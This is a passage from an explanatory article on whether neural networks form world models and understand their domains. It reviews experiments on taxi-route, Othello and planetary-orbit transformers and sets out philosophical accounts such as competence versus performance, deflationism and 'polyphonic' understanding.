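| Routes that stay on the map | 91.5% | 97.3% |
| Routes that reach the destination despite detours | 63.1% | 71.9% |
| Compression | 0.52 | 0.69 |

(Their detour result without the repair is higher than the original 51 per cent, which came from a much smaller sample.) Adding the true position shows that much of the map still works once the position is clear, but not that the network can find the position unaided. More than a quarter of the detour routes still failed with the repair, so a weak position signal, at least as this repair treats it, doesn't fully explain the failures.

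The reanalysis also casts doubt on what the compression test measures. For each of 146 pairs of routes, the researchers could read the correct shared intersection from the network's state after either route, even for the 94 pairs that failed the test. The failures arose later, in the continuations. When the researchers kept the routes the same and moved the destination further away, the compression score fell from 0.98 to 0.17.

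The scoring is very strict for long trips. Each pair has 30 continuations, and a single step below the 1 per cent threshold fails the pair. For the most distant destinations, a typical continuation had 85 moves, so the network had to pass at about 2,550 steps without a failure. With an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of failing at each step, it would succeed only 8 per cent of the time (0.999^2550). *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) proposes another test of output that avoids such thresholds. The compression test can also be too lenient, because a network can make the same mistakes after both routes and still pass. Early in its training, one network scored 0.40 although fewer than 2 per cent of its routes stayed on the map.

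Vafa and colleagues do not appear to have published a reply. They could fairly point out that their definition of recovering a map depends only on output. A network must be able to generate every legal route and no illegal ones, and the random-walk network fails that test whatever is inside it. Their conclusion also holds up much better for the other two networks, which the low distinction scores had correctly singled out. Beckmann and colleagues could reliably identify only 13 to 17 per cent of intersections in those networks, and moving the taxi worked reliably for a similar share.

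The type of route seems to matter more than the amount of training. The network trained on altered shortest paths was the same size as the random-walk network and processed nearly twice as many tokens, counting repeats, but its map was far worse. Unlike a shortest path, which shows only one sensible route, a random walk also shows where the side streets lead.

Like Bhatia's puzzle network, the random-walk network fails in situations that were rare in training, but researchers found that the random-walk network had the relevant knowledge and used it. Similarly, a driver who has an accurate map but loses track of where the car is can take a wrong turn, and a better map would not make that driver reliable.

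### The board inside an Othello player

The idea of looking for a world model in a network's internal states owes much to a 2022 experiment. Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a transformer to predict moves in Othello, a game in which players place discs on an eight-by-eight board and flip their opponent's discs. The network received only lists of moves, without the board or the rules, but it learned to make legal moves almost all the time.

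Li and colleagues used probes to read the contents of each square from the network's internal states. *Large language models learn to represent the world*, a summary of the experiment, reports that simple linear probes were wrong about 25 per cent of the time, barely better than on an untrained network. More flexible probes were wrong about 5 per cent of the time on a network trained on computer-generated games. They showed no such improvement when applied to an untrained network, so the lower error wasn't simply the result of the probes computing the board state themselves.

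The researchers then altered the internal state so that it encoded a different disc on one square, and the network's predictions changed to moves that were legal on the altered board. In 2023 Neel Nanda, Andrew Lee and Martin Wattenberg found that linear probes also worked well if they classified each disc as belonging to the current player or the opponent. The first linear probes had worked less well because they classified discs as black or white.

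Three of the original researchers, Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, later proposed a definition based on this kind of evidence in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* (2025). Under their definition, a network learns and uses a world model if its computation passes through a representation of the process behind the data. The Othello network is a good candidate, even though later work found that it updates its representation of the board with many narrow rules.

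The results of the output tests partly agree. Vafa and colleagues applied these tests to two Othello networks in 2024. The network trained on computer-generated games did well and played almost perfectly after forced detours. The one trained on championship games did poorly and failed as soon as the detours began. As with the taxi routes, training on more varied moves produced the more robust network.

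A year later, a group led by the same researcher questioned whether such networks can apply their board to new tasks (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025, *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*). The group gave each board an arbitrary label, 0 or 1, and trained networks further on a few labelled games. A network that relies on the board should give the same label to two games that lead to the same board. On a scale where 1 is perfect, a transformer already trained on Othello scored 0.70 and one without that training scored 0.71, so the Othello training gave no advantage.

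The networks made more similar predictions for different boards when those boards allowed the same next moves. Vafa and colleagues took this as evidence that the networks rely on the set of legal moves rather than the full board. The taxi network also groups intersections by their legal moves, but Beckmann and colleagues could still tell nearly all the intersections apart and use them to change its route. This suggests that a network may instead have a detailed world model whose most prominent features are the ones that help with its usual task. Further training on a handful of examples may then pick up those features first.

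### Planets without Newton's law

The same 2025 study asked for more than a map or a board. Johannes Kepler described planetary orbits as ellipses, which is enough to predict where a planet will go. Isaac Newton explained the ellipses with a law of force that also applies to falling apples and tides:

*F* = *G* *m*₁*m*₂ / *r*²

Here *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the masses of two bodies, *r* is the distance between them and *G* is a constant. A physicist would want a network to have something like Newton's law, because the law applies to problems other than orbits.

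Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer with 109 million weights on ten million simulated sequences of planetary positions. It predicted orbits in new solar systems almost perfectly, with an *R*² above 0.9999. They then trained it further to predict the force on each planet. When they supplied 1 per cent of the true forces for our own solar system, it predicted the rest poorly.

In a larger version, the researchers used a program to search for a formula that fitted the network's predicted forces. It found a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems, and none resembled Newton's. In one formula, the force depended on cos(cos(2.19*m*₁)) and not on distance. When they gave a comparison model the true masses, positions and velocities, the search recovered the correct law every time. They concluded that the transformer had learned piecemeal rules instead of one law.

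The strange formulas are weaker evidence than they look, because a search program will return some formula even when the predictions are mostly noise. The poor predictions matter more, but they came from a network that had been trained further, which may have changed its internal representations.

Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Observer Effect in World Models* that this is what happened. They trained simple probes on networks without altering the networks, and report that the probes recovered the way force falls with the square of distance, even for unfamiliar systems. The probes reached correlations above 0.90, while tests that retrained the network could give correlations as low as about 0.05. When they repeated the orbit experiment, further training led the network to discard changing quantities such as speed and distance and rely on constants such as mass. This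 fits the published formulas, three of which contain only a mass.

One possible reply is that a scientist who knew Newton's law would find it easier to learn about forces. If a little training on forces makes the network lose the relevant information, that information was not available to it in the way a physicist's knowledge is. The probes show that the network carries information about force, but not that it uses this information to predict orbits.

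It may not need to. Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, trained transformers on simpler orbits and varied how many past positions each could use. They supplied positions as continuous numbers, whereas the original network had received each coordinate as one of 7,000 separate tokens and had to learn which tokens stood for nearby places. With 100 past positions, probes recovered the dimensions of the ellipse almost perfectly (*R*² of about 0.998) and the force less well (about 0.9). With only two, they recovered the force better (about 0.999) than the ellipse (about 0.9).

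A standard approximation shows why two positions favour the force. If *r*(*t*) is now the planet's position at time *t*, *a*(*t*) its acceleration and Δ*t* a short interval, then

*r*(*t* + Δ*t*) ≈ 2*r*(*t*) − *r*(*t* − Δ*t*) + *a*(*t*)Δ*t*²

The first two terms continue the planet's motion in a straight line, and the last bends it towards the sun. Acceleration is force divided by mass, so a network given only two positions needs something equivalent to the force. A network given 100 positions can fit an ellipse and follow it. Liu and colleagues found that using more positions also made predictions more accurate, because an estimate from many positions is less sensitive to noise.

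The Kepler-like network therefore has a world model too, and it predicts orbits better. It should do worse when something knocks a planet off its ellipse, because the planet's earlier positions would then be misleading, while the law of force would still hold. Liu and colleagues speculate that the force-based network would handle unfamiliar cases better. Because they relied on probes, a useful next step would be to change the force encoded in that network's state and check whether the planet's predicted path bends as Newton's law requires.

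Even passing would show only that a network represents and uses the right law. Gupta and Pruthi (2026) argue in *Beyond World Models* that this is still not enough for human-level understanding.

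## Rival accounts of what models understand

Two people can agree about everything researchers have found inside the taxi network and still disagree about whether it understands the streets of Manhattan, because they may mean different things by "understands" or differ on how much a wrong turn counts against it. The main accounts of machine understanding differ on both points.

### Competence and performance

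In *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, Millière and Rathkopf (2024) adapt psychologists' distinction between competence and performance to language models. They define performance as how closely a system's behaviour meets a standard of success on a task, and competence as its computational capacity to meet that standard under ideal conditions. A student who cheats performs well without competence, and a knowledgeable student who panics performs badly despite having it. Millière and Rathkopf complain that researchers apply the distinction to language models almost entirely in one direction, questioning whether successes show competence but accepting failures as evidence that it is missing.

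Anthropocentric bias is the tendency to hold models to human standards without good reason. One form, "auxiliary oversight", is assuming that a failure always shows a missing competence, when something incidental may have caused it. Another, "mechanistic chauvinism", is assuming that a model isn't really competent if it succeeds by a method unlike ours. It would be mechanistic chauvinism, for example, to deny that Claude's method for 36 + 59 is addition just because it doesn't carry the one.

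The way researchers ask a question can lower a model's score for reasons unrelated to the ability being tested. In a study cited by Millière and Rathkopf, Hu and Frank asked models which is the better sentence, "Every child has studied" or "Every child have studied." They also compared the probabilities the models gave the two sentences, and the models often did better on this measure. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) makes a similar point about tests of whether a model can follow someone else's false belief. A model without chat training may be unable to answer in the required format, yet still give the right completion a higher probability.

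Unequal conditions can also distort comparisons between models and people. Lakretz and colleagues found that people beat language models at matching verbs to subjects across nested clauses, but only the people had received instructions, training and feedback. When Lampinen put a few examples in the prompt, the models did as well as people or better.

Competence "under ideal conditions" needs some limit, or one could blame any failure on the conditions. Millière and Rathkopf count a demand as auxiliary only if it is conceptually independent of the capacity under test. This criterion is easy enough to apply to grammar but harder to apply elsewhere. Lewis and Mitchell found that models got worse at letter analogies when the alphabet was shuffled, and concluded that the models lacked a general ability to draw analogies. Webb and colleagues replied that the shuffled version also requires counting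 positions, which the models were bad at without tools. Whether the models failed at analogy depends on whether following an unfamiliar order is part of the analogy or an auxiliary demand.

### Whether to use the word at all

Deflationists think words like "understand" mislead people about language models, and would rather describe the models in terms of statistics and matrix multiplication. Queloz and Beckmann count Emily Bender and the AI researcher Murray Shanahan among them. One argument for the view is that a system trained only on text can't learn meaning, because nothing in its training connects words with things. According to Millière and Buckner, Bender and Alexander Koller made this argument in 2020. They imagined a highly intelligent octopus that taps a telegraph cable between two islands and learns to imitate the islanders' messages. When an islander invents a catapult and describes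 it, they argue, the octopus can't understand what it is, having never come across such a thing.

If text patterns are all a model has, it should do well only where a question resembles familiar text. The ciphers and altered riddles fit this prediction. But Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, doubt that text cuts a model off from the world. Cats cause people to write about cats, and that writing shapes the model's internal states. The causal link can be indirect. A drop in pressure causes both a storm and a barometer's reading, so the reading represents the coming storm without being caused by it. The octopus could also form hypotheses about what lies behind the messages, as scientists do about things too small to see, though Goldstein and Levinstein admit there is little direct evidence that language models do this.

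Queloz and Beckmann have a different reply, which they call the reintroduction argument. Suppose a model suggests a surprising diagnosis and a doctor has to decide whether to trust it.

1. A description in terms of matrix multiplication is equally true of good and bad diagnoses, so it doesn't help her.
2. The model's average score tells her little about this case, which is unusual.
3. She could look only at similar past cases, but which cases are similar depends on what disease the patient has, and that is what she is trying to find out.
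4. She therefore has to ask about the process behind the answer, such as whether it is sensitive to the causes of the disease and would survive an irrelevant change in the case report.
5. Philosophers use the same questions to say what understanding is, so she has brought the notion back, whatever she calls it.

The argument works better against people who think that only the output matters than against deflationists. An engineer can ask whether a weather model gets its forecasts from the physics of the atmosphere or from an accident in the data, and nobody concludes that the program understands storms. A deflationist can accept every distinction the doctor needs and still reject the word "understanding", because it suggests further abilities, such as explaining the diagnosis. Queloz and Beckmann themselves want to drop some of those suggestions when applying the word to models. The remaining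 dispute is mostly about whether a word that needs so much adjustment will mislead people more than it helps them.

Queloz and Beckmann (2026), in *Why We Care About Understanding*, explain why the word "understanding" is so hard to give up. People rarely see enough of someone's work to know how reliable that person is, so they use signs of understanding, such as a good explanation, as a quick guide. This also helps explain a published version of the argument from failure, in which Mitchell and Krakauer treat AI systems' unpredictable errors as "key indicators of their lack of understanding". But signs that work for people may not work for models. In the potemkin study, correct definitions were a poor guide to whether a model could use a concept.

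### Representations and beliefs

Goldstein and Levinstein survey the main philosophical theories of representation and argue that language models satisfy the conditions each one sets. On their account, the models' internal states carry information about the world, affect the output, support recognisable reasoning, share the structure of what they stand for, and result from selection. Selection matters because it gives a state a function, which the state can fail to perform. For example, if training preserved a state because it tracked whether the subject of a sentence was singular, then tracking this is its function, and it is in error when it gets the number wrong. Covering several theories strengthens the argument, because someone who rejects one of them can still accept the conclusion on the basis of another.

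Beliefs and desires also require stable dispositions to act, and Goldstein and Levinstein leave open whether models have them. Coding agents seem to act on beliefs when they plan, test and revise over many steps, but users set their goals and each session starts afresh. A bigger worry is that slightly rewording a prompt can change what a model does. Goldstein and Levinstein suggest that each conversation may create a separate agent with its own beliefs, or that a stable goal, such as pleasing the user, may explain the different outputs. The first suggestion implies that Llama had one belief about 9.8 and 9.11 in its chat format and another after a plain "Q:". It seems more natural to say that it had no settled belief about them.

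Using a representation perfectly doesn't show that a model can build a new one. In *Map Users and Mapmakers*, Wu (2026) imagines two systems that have the same map of six places and the same procedure for finding routes, so they give the same answer to every question about the map. Both then receive reports on which of the fifteen possible connections exist in a different environment. One draws a new map, while the other keeps using the old one. No test on the first map could have revealed this difference. Similarly, finding a map of Manhattan inside the taxi network doesn't show that the network could learn the streets of Boston from a list of them.

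### Concepts, facts and principles

Beckmann and Queloz distinguish three tiers of understanding and tie each to something researchers can look for inside a model:

- Conceptual understanding requires a feature that unites the many ways a thing can appear, as the Golden Gate Bridge feature does.
- State-of-the-world understanding requires connections between features, such as one from Michael Jordan to basketball, and the ability to keep track of changes.
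- Principled understanding requires a compact circuit that covers many facts at once, like the circles for modular addition.

This replaces a general question about language models with one that researchers can investigate, about a particular model on a particular task. It also suggests what errors to expect. A model that has learned the facts but not the principle should handle familiar cases and fail on new ones, as GPT-4 did with uncommon cipher shifts.

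Actual models don't always fit the tiers. GPT-4 could name Tom Cruise's mother but, given her name, could not name her son, so it is unclear whether it had learned that they were mother and son. Claude adds 36 and 59 by combining a rough estimate with a table of last digits, which is neither a list of memorised sums nor a single compact rule. A tier also describes only the best mechanism a model has for a task, and a cruder one may produce the answer. Beckmann and Queloz accept that models can contain both kinds of mechanism, and their later work is largely about the consequences.

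### Patchwork by default

Freeborn (2026), in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, counts a network as understanding a property of a system if the network contains an internal model that tracks real regularities and yields reliable predictions. A regularity is real if describing it takes less space than listing the data and it supports predictions much better than chance. Freeborn thinks networks often meet this standard, but that their understanding is usually fragmented, for three reasons. A network flexible enough to learn a rule can also fit the data piece by piece. Training proceeds by small improvements, so it tends to reach a locally adequate solution first. Once the errors are small, further training does little to reorganise the network.

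Freeborn borrows Votsis's term "monstrous" for a theory whose parts do not support one another. If a network's knowledge is monstrous, its correct answers to some test questions are little evidence that it will answer related ones correctly.

Freeborn illustrates what unification can require with an experiment on Tycho Brahe's observations of Mars. One system fitted the planet's position in the sky as a curve over time, which captured the periodic motion but did not derive it from an orbit. The other, a network that could adjust only the parameters of a simple elliptical orbit model, arrived at an eccentricity (how far an orbit departs from a circle) of about 0.096, close to the modern value of 0.093. Freeborn acknowledges that, because the ellipse was built in, it is debatable how much of the understanding belongs to the network.

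All of Freeborn's examples have a precisely defined target, and the paper leaves language models for later work. The hypothesis is also hard to test. According to Freeborn, unification typically occurs only when training strongly favours simpler solutions and the domain has a regularity to discover. Unless one can say beforehand how strongly training must favour them, both a patchwork and a unified mechanism will fit the hypothesis. For instance, Llama-3.1-8B uses largely the same few neurons to add months, hours and plain numbers, although it is a general language model. This could be a counterexample, or its training may have favoured simpler solutions strongly enough.

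### Many mechanisms behind one answer

Queloz and Beckmann dislike the word "fractured" because it implies that something whole has broken, while a collection of mechanisms can be efficient and robust. They prefer "polyphonic", meaning many-voiced. They compare a transformer to a jury with a new panel each day. Each panel represents a layer. It reads the notes that earlier panels left on a table, which represents the residual stream, and adds its own. On the last day the jury has to give one verdict. No one is in charge of the jurors, some of whom are experts while others judge witnesses by their manner.

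Part of their evidence is that models often have more than one way to do the same task. To complete a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", GPT-2 Small uses attention heads that copy "Mary" from earlier in the sentence. If researchers suppress one of these heads, others in later layers compensate. Chen and colleagues searched GPT-2 twenty times for a small set of connections that could do a task with all the others masked, penalising connections that earlier searches had used. They found several sets with little overlap.

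On the polyphonic account, a model understands what it is doing in a given case if its output comes from "sound circuitry". Circuitry is sound to the extent that its states match the parts of the domain that matter for the task, so that it would be reliable if it controlled the output. It need not be the same circuitry every time. There are four conditions:

| Condition | What goes wrong otherwise | Example |
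|---|---|---|
| Sound circuitry is present | Nothing in the model could do the task reliably | A network that has only memorised its sums |
| The case recruits it | It stays dormant | Arithmetic rules in Llama-3 that cover only certain numbers |
| The case recruits it correctly | It works from the wrong starting point | The taxi network losing its position |
| It is in control of the output | Less reliable mechanisms outweigh it | GPT-2 XL and four closing brackets |

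A model that must answer at once may also have too little room for computation, a possibility Queloz and Beckmann take from Millière and Rathkopf. Each problem has a different remedy. A model without the circuitry needs deeper training. If the circuitry is present but inactive or overridden, lighter training afterwards may be enough. A model that is short of computation needs more reasoning tokens.

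They also distinguish the depth of a model's understanding, meaning how accurate and general the circuitry is, from its hold, meaning how reliably that circuitry is correctly recruited and in control. Shallow understanding with a firm hold can produce patchy results, as can deep understanding with a weak hold, so output alone can't separate them. On the bracket task, GPT-2 XL had circuitry deep enough to match four brackets, but that circuitry had no hold.

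The account identifies two errors in reasoning about a model's internals. The localisation fallacy is to find a sound circuit that does a task in some cases, see that it is inactive in others, and conclude that nothing sound is at work in those other cases. The heuristic exclusion fallacy is to find that a crude rule contributes to an answer and conclude that the answer doesn't come from sound circuitry. Claude's rough estimate is such a rule, but the table of last digits compensates for it.

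Neither inference is a proof, but the observations behind both are still evidence. If the only good circuit researchers have found is inactive and the model's answers get worse at the same time, the most likely explanation is that no other sound mechanism has replaced it.

### Whether any failure could count against it

Any wrong answer will fit one of the possible faults, so no single failure can refute the polyphonic account. This easily makes the account too generous, as when Queloz and Beckmann suggest that GPT-4o's trouble with the ABAB poem may be an example of polyphonic understanding and not an illusion of understanding. They admit that they can't tell from the evidence whether the model had any circuitry for rhyming. By their own definition of understanding, GPT-4o at most understood the definition of an ABAB rhyme scheme. It did not understand what it was doing when it wrote "soft",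 because sound circuitry did not control that output.

The account becomes testable when someone specifies which condition failed. If other mechanisms outweighed the right one, strengthening it should correct the answer, but the intervention must not supply the answer itself. The bracket experiment meets this requirement. The steering of syllogisms doesn't, because it relied on labels the researchers supplied. Giving the taxi network its true position is an intermediate case, since it supplies part of the information needed to choose the move but not the move itself.

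The claim that something sound is present somewhere in a large network is harder to test, because the network contains far too many possible circuits for a search to rule them all out. Searches can also turn up circuits that contribute little to what the network does, as Millière and Rathkopf warn. Some of the sets that Chen and colleagues found may be of this kind, since each had to work with the rest of the model masked. A stricter condition would require the circuitry to affect the output in at least some ordinary cases.

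The broader claim that language models are polyphonic could also be false. It would be doubtful if, for most abilities, switching off one mechanism removed the ability however the prompt was worded, and no other mechanism compensated.

### How unified people are

Queloz and Beckmann contrast models with people, in whom they say doing something, explaining it and spotting mistakes in it go together reliably enough for one to be evidence of the others. They don't claim that the brain is a single mechanism, and neuroscientists have found that different neural pathways can support the same ability. They also grant that people who feel sure they understand a familiar mechanism often discover gaps when asked to explain it, but they say people then repair the gaps by testing and revising their ideas, often with pen and paper. Freeborn concedes more, describing much human understanding, such as how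 to catch a ball or play chess, as tacit and probably piecemeal.

Testing this contrast would require giving people and models the same definitions and tasks, then comparing how well success on the definitions predicts success on the tasks. The potemkin study didn't do this. Without that comparison, there is a risk of what the philosopher Cameron Buckner calls "anthropofabulation", judging other minds against an inflated picture of human competence. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) applies the term to people who expect near-perfect grammar from a model but overlook human mistakes. GPT-4o's impossible triangle suggests that people and models do differ, but nobody knows by how much.

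If people may use pen and paper, a fair comparison would also let models write out their reasoning. Queloz and Beckmann cite work by Venhoff and colleagues, who found that a reasoning model's written reasoning consists of a few kinds of steps, such as planning, checking and backtracking. The base model, which hadn't had the reasoning training, already contained internal signatures of these steps. When a simple classifier chose the next step and nudged the base model towards it, most of the gap between the two models closed. The base model could apparently perform the steps, but not reliably at the right time. Queloz and Beckmann call this an "orchestration gap". If further training can close it, the contrast with people may be temporary.

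### From small models to the largest

Much of the evidence for these accounts comes from models that are tiny by the standards of 2026. Queloz and Beckmann treat it as proof of what is possible, arguing that if a small transformer can form sound circuitry, a large one should be able to as well. They add that larger networks, if anything, tend to generalise better. They suggest that training may get stuck less often, simple solutions may take up a larger share of the possible parameter settings, and spare capacity may let a network learn rare tasks that a smaller one does not.

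These reasons make it more likely that large models contain sound circuitry, but they don't show that large models are as polyphonic as small ones. If size favours simple solutions, large models might have fewer, better unified mechanisms, and interference might be mainly a problem of small models. If the spare capacity goes to rare tasks, large models might instead have more mechanisms to coordinate. Millière and Buckner are similarly cautious about whether tidy procedures found in transformers trained on formal tasks carry over to models trained on ordinary text. The two routes from Dallas to Austin in Claude 3.5 Haiku show that polyphony isn't confined to research models, but that model dates from 2024.

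Researchers could investigate this with a family of models that differ only in size. For each model, they could count how many separate circuits can do the same task, and measure how often strengthening the most reliable components corrects a wrong answer. If both numbers fell steadily with size, the polyphonic account would describe GPT-2 better than the models people now use. Only the developers of the largest models could run these tests on them, because outsiders can't examine the weights. Queloz and Beckmann note that companies' reports on new models increasingly include evidence about internal features and circuits.
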